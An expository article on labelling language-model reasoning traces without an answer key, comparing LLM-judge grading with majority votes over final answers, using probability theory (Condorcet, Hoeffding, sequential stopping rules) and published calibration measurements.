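# Labelling reasoning traces without an answer key: a teacher model's grades compared with majority votes over final answers

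## Two ways to mark a reasoning trace when the right answer is unknown

A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its final answer, together with that answer. On a hard mathematics problem, a trace can run to thousands of words of attempts, corrections and checks. People who train or test these models often need to know which traces are right. If they have an answer key, a short program can compare each final answer with it. But many questions have no key, because writing one takes expert time and, for some questions, nobody knows the answer yet.

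There are two common substitutes for an answer key. In one, a second model reads the trace and gives a verdict. In the other, the original model answers the same question many times, and the most common final answer is accepted if a large enough share of the traces agree on it. The *student* is the model whose traces need marking. A *teacher* is another model, usually a stronger one, that grades the student's traces or supplies answers for them. A *judge* is any language model used to decide whether a trace or an answer is correct. A *pseudo-label* is an answer that a trainer or tester treats as correct although no one has checked it.

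### Getting the answer out of the trace

*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) describes a trace as a chain of thought followed by a final summary, from which a program parses the answer. Trainers make the answer easier to parse by fixing the format in advance. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the training template puts the reasoning and the answer inside separate pairs of tags. For mathematics problems, the model must also give its final answer in a set format, such as a box, so that a simple rule can find it. For arithmetic, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, took the first number after the words "The answer is".

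The grade depends on where in the trace the parser looks for the answer. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports traces thousands of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), typically with many proposed answers before the single one at the end. A parser that takes a number from the middle will grade a guess that the model later abandoned.

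Before the votes are counted, the answers need normalising so that 0.5 and 1/2 count as the same answer. For short text answers, fixed rules are often not enough. *D-Mem* (2026), which describes a memory system for AI agents, uses a language model to group answers instead, and gives "Jan 2023" and "January 2023" as an example of a match. Some traces contain no usable answer. *PaceReasoner* (2026), a method for training models to answer briefly, leaves a question without a pseudo-label if the parser finds no answer in any of its traces. If only some traces fail to parse, researchers have to decide whether to count them in the total. Seven votes out of 16 traces is less than half, but if three traces have no answer and are excluded, seven out of 13 is more than half.

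Majority voting needs a short final answer to extract. Wang and colleagues restrict their method to problems whose answers come from a fixed set. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Voting*, tried to loosen this restriction for translation and summarisation by scoring each output on how similar in meaning it is to the others, but ordinary vote counting is still restricted in this way. A judge can read an essay or a proof as easily as a number, though it may not grade them well.

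### What people do with the labels

The simplest way to use the labels is to sample many traces, discard those marked wrong, and fine-tune a model on the rest. Labels can also be used to build preference pairs, each containing a better and a worse response to the same prompt, from which a model learns to favour the better kind. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) built such pairs for judges of image-and-text tasks, using majority votes where earlier practice used known correct answers. Labels can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, or measure how often a model is right.

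Which faults matter depends on how the labels are used. A filter can drop half its questions and still leave plenty to train on, but an accuracy estimate that leaves out the hard questions will be too high.

### Asking a judge

1. Write a prompt that tells the judge what to decide and how to reply.
2. Insert the question and the student's trace, or only its final answer. If a reference answer exists, the prompt may include that too.
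3. Run the judge and read the verdict from its reply.
4. Mark the trace right or wrong accordingly, and repeat for the next trace.

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) print a typical grading prompt in *JURY-RL*. Their judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters, grades student models with 1.7 to 7 billion. Under the prompt, the judge's sole task is to determine whether a mathematical question and an answer match. It must explain its reasoning and then finish with "True" or "False".

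The explanation costs time, and Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, do without it. Their judge reads the whole trace and may reply only "Yes" or "No". They don't even use the reply itself, only the probabilities that the judge assigns to the two words:

$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log p(\text{Yes}) - \log p(\text{No})}{\tau}\right)$$

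Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the score changes. With $\tau = 1$, the score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the total probability of the two answers. Scores below a chosen cutoff are set to zero. The judge uses one step of computation to give the trace a graded mark instead of a pass or fail.

The judge can be a small model trained for the task. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) trains a lightweight verifier on a few problems with known answers, then uses it to pick traces on problems without them. There can also be a legal reason to avoid the strongest judges. *Reasoning Jury* (2026), from Amazon's AGI group, notes that the terms of use of frontier models generally forbid using them to judge traces while training another reasoning model.

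### Counting votes

1. Sample $N$ traces from the model for the same question, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. Extract and normalise the final answer of each.
3. Count the answers. If the commonest one appears $n$ times, its *vote share* is $n/N$.
4. Compare that share with a *threshold*. If the share reaches it, accept the commonest answer as the pseudo-label. If not, *abstain*, which means giving the question no positive label.
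5. Where there is a pseudo-label, mark every trace that ends in it right and all the others wrong.

This is usually called *majority vote*, though Chen and colleagues point out in a footnote that the field uses "majority" to mean a plurality. An answer can therefore win with a quarter of the votes if every other answer gets fewer.

Published versions differ most at step 4. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL* (*test-time reinforcement learning*), set no threshold, so the most common answer always wins. Their method trains a model on unlabelled questions by rewarding the traces that match its own majority vote. In their main experiments, 64 traces vote and 32 of them are used for training. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, require the winning answer to have a share of at least 0.375 of the votes and a lead of more than 0.125 over the runner-up. *Simplify,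 Agree, Distill* (2026) gives one half as an example of a share high enough to trust. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) limits the entropy of the answers, a measure of how widely they spread, and proves that a tight enough limit guarantees that the winning answer has a strict majority.

Any such rule can be judged by its *coverage*, the fraction of questions that receive a label, and its *label precision*, the fraction of accepted labels that are correct. A *false majority*, where the most common answer is wrong, lowers precision if the rule accepts it. Raising the threshold can only reduce coverage, but it is done in the hope of increasing precision.

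### Origins

Majority voting began as a way to answer questions. In 2022 Wang and colleagues at Google proposed self-consistency, which samples many chains of thought and returns the most frequent answer. It raised accuracy on every arithmetic benchmark they tried. They argued that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer even when they differ, and that mistaken ones agree less often. Later that year Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, used the same vote to select training data. They sampled 32 traces per question, kept those that reached the most common answer, and fine-tuned the model on them, which improved it. Later work used votes to build preference pairs and reinforcement-learning rewards. Grading by a model developed separately, in chatbot testing, where open-ended questions have no answer key. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues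 (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, were the first to study the approach systematically and named it "LLM-as-a-judge", though they acknowledge that it was also used in an earlier blog post of their own and in several concurrent papers.

### Who votes, what gets graded, what the judge sees

"Judge or vote?" sounds like one choice, but papers that use the same words for their method can differ in three ways.

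TTRL takes a majority vote over the student's own answers. The answers could equally well come from a teacher that answers each question many times, or from several different models. Voting can also combine verdicts on a trace instead of final answers. *Reasoning Jury* has several models judge the same trace and then reach a moderated consensus, and in one timing test Chen and colleagues combined four verdicts from their judge by majority. Both of these are forms of judging, so evidence about voting on answers does not carry over to them.

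A majority vote grades only the final answer. Huang and colleagues give the example of a restaurant bill with a $10 appetiser, four $20 entrées and a 20% tip. Two traces reach $108. A third forgets the appetiser, takes the tip on the entrées alone and reaches $96. The vote correctly marks the third trace wrong but doesn't show where the mistake is. It would also have marked that trace right if two mistakes had cancelled out to give $108. A judge can in principle find the bad step, and *Reasoning Jury* is designed to look for such defects. Whether a judge does so in practice depends on the prompt. Chen and colleagues describe their judge as assessing both the reasoning and the final answer, but in the prompt they print, they ask it only whether a question and an answer match.

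The last difference is whether the judge sees a reference answer. Zheng and colleagues distinguish judges that compare two responses, judges that score one response alone, and judges that are given a reference solution. The grader in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) is the third kind. It receives the true answer and checks whether the model's answer means the same thing, so it needs the answer key that is missing here. A *reference-free* judge has to work out whether the answer is right, which is far harder, so a good score for a judge with a reference is little evidence that a judge without one will do well.

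Chen and colleagues include a hybrid of the two methods among their baselines, called LLM-KD (for knowledge distillation). The teacher answers each problem once, without reading the student's traces, and its answer becomes the pseudo-label that the student learns to match. As in a majority vote, each trace is marked by comparing its final answer with the pseudo-label, but here the label depends only on the teacher. If the teacher gets a problem wrong, every student trace that solves it correctly is marked wrong.

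### Two problems with sixteen traces each

Suppose a student writes 16 traces for each of two problems. The answers fall into groups of 10, 4, 1 and 1 on problem A, and groups of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 on problem B. The threshold is 0.5.

Problem A has a top share of 10/16 = 0.625, so the vote accepts the most common answer and marks ten traces right and six wrong. That answer may still be incorrect. If the true answer is the one with four votes, the vote mislabels 14 of the 16 traces. It marks ten wrong traces right and four correct traces wrong, and only the remaining two get the correct label.

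Problem B has a top share of 5/16 = 0.3125, which is below the threshold, so all 16 traces stay unmarked and coverage over the two problems is one half. The stricter-looking rule of Yan and colleagues gives the same result here, since B falls short of 0.375 and its leading answer is only one vote ahead. With no threshold, as in TTRL, the five traces with the leading answer would be marked right. Problems like B are not rare among hard questions. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* looked at 9,218 problems on which at most six of eight attempts by a small Qwen model agreed, and on 28% of them no answer reached one half. That set leaves out easy problems by design, so the figure for an ordinary mix would be lower.

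A judge would give a verdict on all 32 traces, including those for problem B. Unlike the vote, a judge that grades traces one at a time can give inconsistent verdicts, for instance by approving two traces for problem B that end in different numbers.

If the labels are used for reinforcement learning, the usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples a group of traces for one question and gives each a reward, here 1 if marked right and 0 if marked wrong. It then subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. On problem A, the ten traces marked right score (1 − 0.625)/0.484 ≈ +0.77 and the other six score about −1.29. The update makes the tokens of positively scored traces more probable and those of negatively scored traces less probable. A cap on each change and a penalty for differing from a reference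 copy of the model keep the updates small.

GRPO needs a group of traces per question whatever the source of the labels. Once those 32 traces exist, the further model calls come to this:

| Procedure | Problem A | Problem B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on final answers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge reads every trace | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Judge reads each distinct answer once | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Judge reads only the commonest answer | 1 | 1 | 2 |
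| Teacher answers, program matches | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The two middle rows work only for a judge that grades answers and ignores the steps. Chen and colleagues timed the method that needs the fewest judge calls, which is to grade only the most common answer to each question. Their training step took about 100 seconds without any checking, and judging 128 questions added about 80 seconds. With eight traces per question, reading every trace would have taken 1,024 calls instead of 128.

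When the traces don't come in groups, the judge needs fewer calls than the vote. If a dataset has one trace per question, the judge needs a single call for each, whereas a vote needs 15 more traces per question to match the example above. Judge calls can also be shorter. The judge in Chen and colleagues' timing test wrote 464 tokens per reply on average, and Shen and colleagues' judge needs only one step, while a new student trace can take thousands of tokens. But the judge may be ten times the student's size, so each of its tokens takes more compute.

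## What probability theory says about votes, thresholds and repeated grading

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem about groups that choose between two options by majority vote, such as a jury deciding on guilt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its two conditions in modern form. Each voter must have the same probability $p$ of being right, with $p$ greater than one half, and the voters must be right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. With $p = 0.6$, the majority is right about 79% of the time in a group of 15 and about 95% of the time in a group of 63.

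Each vote is like a toss of a biased coin that lands on the correct answer with probability $p$. Over many votes, the share that are correct settles near $p$, so the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right if $p$ is above one half and almost certain to be wrong if $p$ is below it.

### Whether traces are independent votes

For a single question, separately sampled traces are statistically independent, because the weights, prompt and sampling settings fix a probability for every possible final answer and each trace is a fresh draw from those probabilities. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, confirm that the standard theory needs no correction in this case. The theory does need correction when traces branch from a shared opening stretch of reasoning, or when the software reuses random numbers across a batch.

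Condorcet's other condition, that $p$ is above one half, is not guaranteed to hold on this particular question. All the traces share the question's wording and the model's weights, and if these lead the model to misread a phrase, it will misread it in most of the traces. Sampling more traces won't correct this, because it averages out only what varies from trace to trace.

Condorcet's theorem can fail for a model that is right more often than not when averaged over many questions. For example, if every question has two possible answers, a model might be right in 80% of its traces on seven questions in ten and in 20% on the other three. A random trace on a random question is then right with probability 0.62, and applying the theorem to that figure would predict near-perfect labels from a large enough vote. But as the number of traces per question grows, the majority becomes certain to be right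 on the seven questions and wrong on the three, so its accuracy levels off at 70%. The theorem doesn't apply to the average because traces on a randomly chosen question are not independent. One wrong trace is a sign that the question is hard and that the other traces are probably wrong too.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a fundamental tension between the independence and competence conditions. Votes are independent only when everything the voters have in common is held fixed, but then there will be cases in which the voters are more often wrong than right. It suggests assuming only that voters are competent more often than not. Larger groups then still do better, but they never become infallible. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) reached a similar limit. If all jurors see the same evidence, the probability of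 a correct majority converges, as the jury grows, to the probability that the evidence is not misleading. When votes are taken over a model's answers, the model's reading of the question corresponds to this shared evidence.

The dependence can be put as a number. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two traces on the same question when the question itself is drawn at random. As an estimate of the model's average over all questions, $n$ traces on one question are worth

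$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, which never exceeds $1/\rho$. In the example above $\rho$ is 0.32, so a thousand traces on one question reveal about as much about average accuracy as three traces on three different questions. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe measured $\rho$ for Claude Haiku 4.5, scoring agreement with the leading answer instead of correctness. They found 0.44 on grade-school word problems and 0.48 on competition problems, so the ceiling is about two. They also show that if traces are the only cost, the most precise estimate of the average comes from one scored trace per question, spread over as many questions as possible. This is a warning for anyone who uses votes to measure a model. For labelling one question it doesn't matter, because there the only thing that can go wrong is $p$ itself, or bad luck in the draw.

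### A wrong mode and an unlucky sample

Haoyu Wang, Ru Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these two errors. Call the model's most probable answer to a question its *mode*. The mode may be wrong, which they call population-majority bias. Or the sample may put some other answer in front, which they call finite-rollout variation. Let $B$ be 1 if the mode is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let $V$ be the probability that a vote among $m$ traces misses the mode. The probability of a wrong label is then

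$$U = (1-B)\,V + B\,(1-V).$$

If the vote picks the mode, the label is correct exactly when the mode is correct. When the mode is wrong, the label can therefore be correct only if the vote misses the mode.

Increasing $m$ reduces $V$ and does nothing to $B$. For questions with two possible answers and independent traces, of which each is right with probability $p$, the paper proves

$$V \le \exp\!\left(-2m\left(p-\tfrac12\right)^2\right).$$

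This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average of independent, bounded quantities can stray from its expected value. The paper's analysis takes $m$ to be odd, but the proof also covers even numbers with any fixed rule for ties. The exact probabilities come from the binomial distribution:

| Traces | Bound, $p=0.6$ | Exact, $p=0.6$ | Bound, $p=0.7$ | Exact, $p=0.7$ |
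|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.726 | 0.213 | 0.278 | 0.050 |
| 32 | 0.527 | 0.128 | 0.077 | 0.010 |
| 64 | 0.278 | 0.054 | 0.006 | 0.0004 |

In the exact columns, ties are settled by a coin toss. Counting every tie as an error raises the figures for 16 traces to 0.284 and 0.074, still well below the bound. The bound reflects how the error falls as traces are added, but it overestimates how many are needed. At $p = 0.6$, it gives 150 traces for a 5% error, when fewer than 70 are enough.

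The same table also covers questions where the mode is wrong. At $p = 0.4$, the figures in the $p = 0.6$ columns give the probability that the label is *right*. One trace is right 40% of the time, a vote among 16 traces 21% of the time, and a vote among 64 only 5%. As the number of traces grows, the vote's average error over a set of questions approaches the fraction of questions whose mode is wrong. A decisive majority looks the same whether it is right or wrong, and Haoyu Wang and colleagues point out that this fraction is generally impossible to identify without some outside source of correct answers.

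Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Test-Time Scaling*, prove the corresponding result for any number of possible answers: if even one wrong answer is more probable than the right one, the accuracy of the vote tends to zero as the sample grows. On problem 3 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the answer 2 more often than the correct answer, 4. Accuracy on that problem fell as they increased the number of votes towards 30, as the theorem predicts, while on two other problems it rose and levelled off. The size of the fall means little, because they ran only five trials per problem and human experts graded the whole solution, not just the final number.

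If there are more than two possible answers and $p$ is above one half, the right answer is still the mode and the bound still holds. But a right answer with a probability of only 0.3 can also win comfortably if the wrong traces scatter over a dozen different numbers. Self-consistency relies on this scatter. The vote's reliability then depends on how far the leading answer is ahead of the next one.

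### How many traces separate first place from second

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Google's Minerva model, explains in an appendix why majority voting stops improving after a modest number of samples, even though the chance that at least one sample is correct keeps growing.

Let the two most probable answers have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and write $s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$. Among $k$ traces, the observed share of answer $i$ has a standard error of $s_i/\sqrt{k}$. Count the two answers as separated when their shares differ by more than two standard errors on each side:

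$$p_1 - \frac{2s_1}{\sqrt{k}} > p_2 + \frac{2s_2}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

Collecting terms gives $(p_1-p_2)\sqrt{k} > 2(s_1+s_2)$, and squaring both sides gives

$$k > \frac{4\,(s_1+s_2)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The formula in the paper omits the square on $s_1+s_2$. The error does not affect the paper's headline figure, which uses the worst case of $p_1 = p_2 = 0.5$ in the numerator, where $s_1+s_2$ equals 1. The condition then becomes $k > 4/(p_1-p_2)^2$, so 64 traces can resolve a gap of 0.25. For rarer answers, the formula overstates the number of traces needed. With probabilities of 0.10 and 0.05, it gives about 830 traces, while the corrected formula gives about 430.

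Even the corrected condition is stricter than it needs to be, because it treats the two shares as if they came from separate samples. A more direct test scores each trace +1 for the first answer, −1 for the second and 0 for anything else. The score has mean $\delta = p_1 - p_2$ and variance $p_1+p_2-\delta^2$, and its average is two standard errors above zero when

$$k > \frac{4\,(p_1+p_2-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}.$$

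Both versions square the gap, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of traces needed. If the observed shares in the two earlier problems with 16 traces each were the true probabilities, Problem A, with 10 votes against 4, would need 21 traces by the direct test, and Problem B, with 5 against 4, would need 572.

### Stopping when the leader is safe

These formulas require $p_1$ and $p_2$, which nobody knows beforehand. *Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) replaces the fixed sample with a stopping rule. After each new trace, the rule tests whether the leading answer is reliably ahead of the runner-up, and whether it is reliably ahead of the remaining answers combined. Sampling stops once both tests succeed, and the returned answer differs from the mode with probability at most $\varepsilon$, which the user chooses.

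Looking at the results after every trace would normally spoil such a guarantee, because a lucky streak turns up sooner or later. The remedy is a kind of bet, which Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, write in a simple form. Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and stakes a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of it on answer $r$ against a rival $a$, trace after trace. The capital grows by a factor of $1+\lambda$ whenever $r$ appears, shrinks by a factor of $1-\lambda$ whenever $a$ appears, and otherwise stays the same. After $N_r$ votes for one and $N_a$ for the other it stands at

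$$(1+\lambda)^{N_r}(1-\lambda)^{N_a}.$$

If $r$ is no more probable than $a$, the gambler has no advantage. By an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939, the probability that the capital *ever* reaches $1/\varepsilon$ is then at most $\varepsilon$. To keep the error probability to 5%, the gambler needs 20 units. With problem A's 10 votes against 4, even the best choice of $\lambda$ gives only 3.8 units.

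A strong rival answer may also not have appeared yet. Ota and colleagues add a test for this, but it is weak on small samples. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, their upper limit on the probability of an unseen answer is still about 0.28 after 16 traces and about 0.10 after 64. Their guarantee also requires the user to name the candidate answer before looking at the data. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe do this by choosing it from a separate pilot sample.

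Cordero-Encinar and Duncan give the expected number of traces before their rule stops as roughly $2(p_1+p_2)\ln(1/\varepsilon)/(p_1-p_2)^2$. Set beside the fixed-sample formulas, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, it comes to this:

| Top two probabilities | Separate intervals | Direct test | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.10 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| 0.625 and 0.25 (problem A) | 24 | 21 | 37 |
| 0.40 and 0.30 | 360 | 276 | 419 |
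| 0.3125 and 0.25 (problem B) | 823 | 572 | 863 |

The first two columns assume the probabilities are already known, and the last column requires more traces because it doesn't. Sampling can stop after about a dozen traces on an easy question, which leaves more of the budget for others. No realistic budget is enough for questions like problem B, so it is sensible to give up on them.

All of these certificates are about the mode. Ota and colleagues call theirs "a guarantee distinct from answer correctness", and on the Olympiad problem above a stopping rule given enough traces would have certified the answer 2. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan also prove that test-time reinforcement learning, which rewards agreement with the model's own vote, sharpens the distribution of answers around the mode, whether or not the mode is correct, so that certification takes fewer traces.

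A certificate for one question is also weak evidence about the next. On the competition problems that Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe gave to Claude Haiku 4.5, the leading answer had on average less than half the probability. A rule set to 5% error nonetheless certified a majority on 24% of the problems. Those certificates may all be correct, but they are not evidence that the model usually has a majority answer.

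### What a threshold buys

A threshold on vote share is cruder than a certificate, but people use it with a more ambitious aim, to filter out wrong answers. Whether it can do so depends on how the vote shares of wrong modes compare with those of right ones. Sampling error only adds noise to this comparison, so we can first assume that there are enough traces to remove it.

A hypothetical set of questions falls into three groups. On 70% of the questions, the mode is right and has a share of 0.8. On 20%, the mode is wrong and has a share of 0.6. On the remaining 10%, no answer has a share above 0.3. A threshold of 0.5 accepts the first two groups, so coverage is 90% and label precision is 70/90, or 78%. Raising the threshold to 0.7 removes the second group, which lowers coverage to 70% but makes every accepted label correct.

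Now let the wrong modes have a share of 0.9 and leave everything else as it was:

| Threshold | Coverage, wrong share 0.6 | Precision | Coverage, wrong share 0.9 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 78% | 90% | 78% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 100% | 90% | 78% |
| 0.85 | 0% | – | 20% | 0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 now achieves nothing, and raising it further to 0.85 discards all the correct labels and keeps the wrong ones. This would be hard to detect from the model's average accuracy or the vote shares without checking a sample of the answers.

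With 16 traces per question, an answer's observed vote share can fall on the other side of the threshold from its true share. A threshold of 0.7 requires at least 12 votes. A correct mode with a true share of 0.8 reaches 12 votes 80% of the time, and an incorrect mode with a true share of 0.6 does so 17% of the time. In the favourable version of the example, coverage drops from 70% to 59% and precision from 100% to 94%.

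It is not even obvious that the *share* is the right thing to put a threshold on. Suppose again that there are two possible answers, equally likely beforehand, and that every trace on every question is right with the same known probability $p$. If $h$ traces back one answer and $l$ back the other, the odds that the first is correct are

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{h-l}.$$

This formula depends on the votes only through the margin $h-l$. At $p = 0.6$, votes of 10 to 6 and 34 to 30 both give odds of about 5 to 1, although the winning shares are 63% and 53%. The formula goes back to Condorcet, and List (2004) re-examines it in *On the significance of the absolute margin*. List's *What is special about the proportion?* shows that the proportion can matter if we relax the classical assumption about the jurors' competence.

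That assumption doesn't hold for labelling, because a model's $p$ varies enormously between questions. The vote share is informative because it helps to show what kind of question the model was given. A share of 0.9 suggests that $p$ is close to either 1 or 0. Only measurement can show how often each case occurs, since that depends on the model and the questions.

### What a judge's verdict is worth

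A judge can also be right most of the time and still produce bad labels. Three numbers decide the matter when it grades traces one at a time. Let $t$ be the true-positive rate, the fraction of right traces that the judge accepts. Let $f$ be the false-positive rate, the fraction of wrong traces that it accepts. And let $\pi$ be the fraction of traces that are right to begin with. Right traces that pass make up $\pi t$ of the total and wrong ones $(1-\pi)f$, so

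$$\text{label precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, derive the counterpart of this formula, which gives the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong.

If a judge with a true-positive rate of $t = 0.9$ and a false-positive rate of $f = 0.2$ grades 1,000 traces from easy questions, of which 800 are right, it accepts 720 right traces and 40 wrong ones, for a precision of 95%. On 1,000 traces from hard questions, of which 200 are right, it accepts 180 right traces and 160 wrong ones. Its precision falls to 53%, even though its true-positive and false-positive rates haven't changed. To reach 95% on the hard set with the same true-positive rate, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 20% to about 1.2%, but a real judge's false-positive rate may well rise on hard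 questions.

By contrast, labels of "wrong" are more reliable on the hard set, where 97% of the rejected traces are wrong, than on the easy set, where only two thirds are. Someone who fine-tunes only on accepted traces can ignore the correct traces that were rejected. In reinforcement learning these mislabelled traces do harm, because training makes traces marked wrong less probable.

A judge can grade traces correctly even when the right answer isn't the most common one, but a majority vote can't. Suppose 40% of the traces on a question are right and 60% share one wrong answer. A large vote would then mark every trace incorrectly. The judge above would reach a precision of 75% if its 20% false-positive rate holds for that wrong answer. If the judge tends to make the same mistake, however, its false-positive rate $f$ on this question may be close to 1. Precision would then be about 38%, slightly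 worse than the 40% from accepting every trace.

### Asking the judge again

The obvious remedy for an unreliable verdict is to ask several times and take the majority. Rautenberg and Schippkus show that with $K$ independent calls, each with a false-positive rate $f$ below one half, the majority's false-positive rate is at most $\exp(-2K(\tfrac12-f)^2)$, the same bound as for votes on answers. With five such calls, the judge in the example would accept 99% of right traces and 5.8% of wrong ones, down from 20% with a single call. Precision on the hard set would rise from 53% to 81%.

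This calculation assumes that each call has an independent chance of catching the mistake. Suppose instead that the judge always misses the error in one wrong trace in five and always catches it in the rest. Its false-positive rate is still 20%, but it accepts the same wrong traces however many times it is called. If each right trace is also either always or never accepted, precision stays at 53%. Repeated grading of one trace removes only the errors that vary between calls, and the same is true of resampling a student's answers to one question.

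Real judges presumably fall somewhere between the two cases. Rautenberg and Schippkus's experimental results closely match their formulas, but the experiments could not have shown where real judges fall. The tasks were to pick out a given word from a short sentence, and the judge was a program that took the correct verdict and flipped it at random a quarter of the time, so its errors were independent by construction.

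## How well agreement among answers predicts correctness

Whether a majority vote can serve as a label depends on how often the model repeats the same wrong answer. Probability theory alone can't determine this, so researchers measure it by taking majority votes on questions that have an answer key and checking the winning answers against the key. The first such measurements, in 2022, were encouraging, but later ones on harder questions have been much more mixed.

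### Early evidence

Wang and colleagues tested self-consistency on four language models with 20 to 540 billion parameters, without fine-tuning any of them. They sampled 40 traces per question and averaged the results over ten runs. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems, Google's PaLM-540B was right 56.5% of the time when it wrote a single trace using the most probable token at each step, and 74.4% of the time when they took the most common answer among 40 traces. A version of GPT-3 improved from 60.1% to 78.0%. On the same problems, the share of traces that gave the most common answer was highly correlated with accuracy, and the team proposed treating low agreement as a sign of uncertainty in the model's answer.

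Voting can raise a model's accuracy and still produce mostly wrong labels. UL2-20B, the smallest of the four models, improved from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K with voting, so nearly 93% of its majority answers were wrong.

Huang and colleagues plotted vote share against accuracy for PaLM-540B on the GSM8K training questions and described the shares as well calibrated. They set no minimum vote share, but their method gave more weight to questions with higher agreement. They kept every trace that reached the winning answer, so a question with a unanimous vote contributed 32 traces to the training set, while one won with a quarter of the votes contributed eight. Wrong winning answers tended to have fewer votes and so contributed fewer traces. After fine-tuning, the model's accuracy under majority voting rose from 74.4% to 82.1% on GSM8K, from 78.2% to 83.0% on a reading test that requires arithmetic,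 and from 90.0% to 94.4% on multiple-choice science questions. These results come from one model, on questions where its majority vote was already right most of the time.

### Calibration

A vote share is *calibrated* if it matches the frequency of being right. Among questions whose top answer has a share of 0.6, about 60% of the top answers should be correct, and likewise at every other share. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the questions into bins by vote share and averages the gap between share and accuracy, giving each bin $b$ a weight according to the number of questions $n_b$ in it:

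$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{share}_b\,\bigr|$$

Votes need not be calibrated. If Condorcet's jurors are each right with probability 0.7, the winning share in a large jury settles near 0.7 even though the majority is almost certainly right, so the vote is underconfident. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, found underconfidence across 39 datasets in which different people had labelled the same items. In one dataset, people judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the vote share differed from the accuracy by an average of 16.9 percentage points. When different language models voted on this task, the difference was 1.5 points.

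Repeated traces from a single model can err in the other direction, because whatever misleads the model affects them all. For such traces, calibration at 0.6 means that when the model's most common answer appears in 60% of traces, it happens to be right on 60% of those questions. This may not hold for a different model or set of questions.

### A threshold of 0.8 on graduate-level science

The largest audit of vote shares comes from a university course. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 course participants had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. Half of the data covers GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The effect of accepting only shares of at least 0.8 can be worked out from the published figures:

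| Model | Majority right, all questions | Coverage at 0.8 | Label precision at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 59% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 58% | 59% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% |

The largest model's answers agreed most often, with the majority answer receiving an average share of 0.89, but the model was no more accurate than the mini model. For GPT-4.1, applying the threshold discarded almost a quarter of the questions and raised precision by four points. GPT-4.1's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.41, compared with 0.22 for the mini model with step-by-step reasoning.

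The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record exact model versions. Ding therefore repeated the comparison of GPT-4.1 with mini on 48 questions, using fixed versions and one prompt. GPT-4.1 again had the higher average share, 0.89 against 0.82, and the two models were equally accurate.

These figures are a poor guide to labelling long reasoning traces, though. Only the third row comes from a model that had to reason before answering, and its result is by far the best. Multiple choice also inflates agreement, since with four options the winner always gets at least a quarter of the votes. When Ding shuffled the options, some of the agreement turned out to come from models favouring a position in the list. Vote share predicted correctness better on AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers from 0 to 999. Its rank correlation with whether the majority answer was correct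 ranged from 0.31 to 0.59, compared with 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA.

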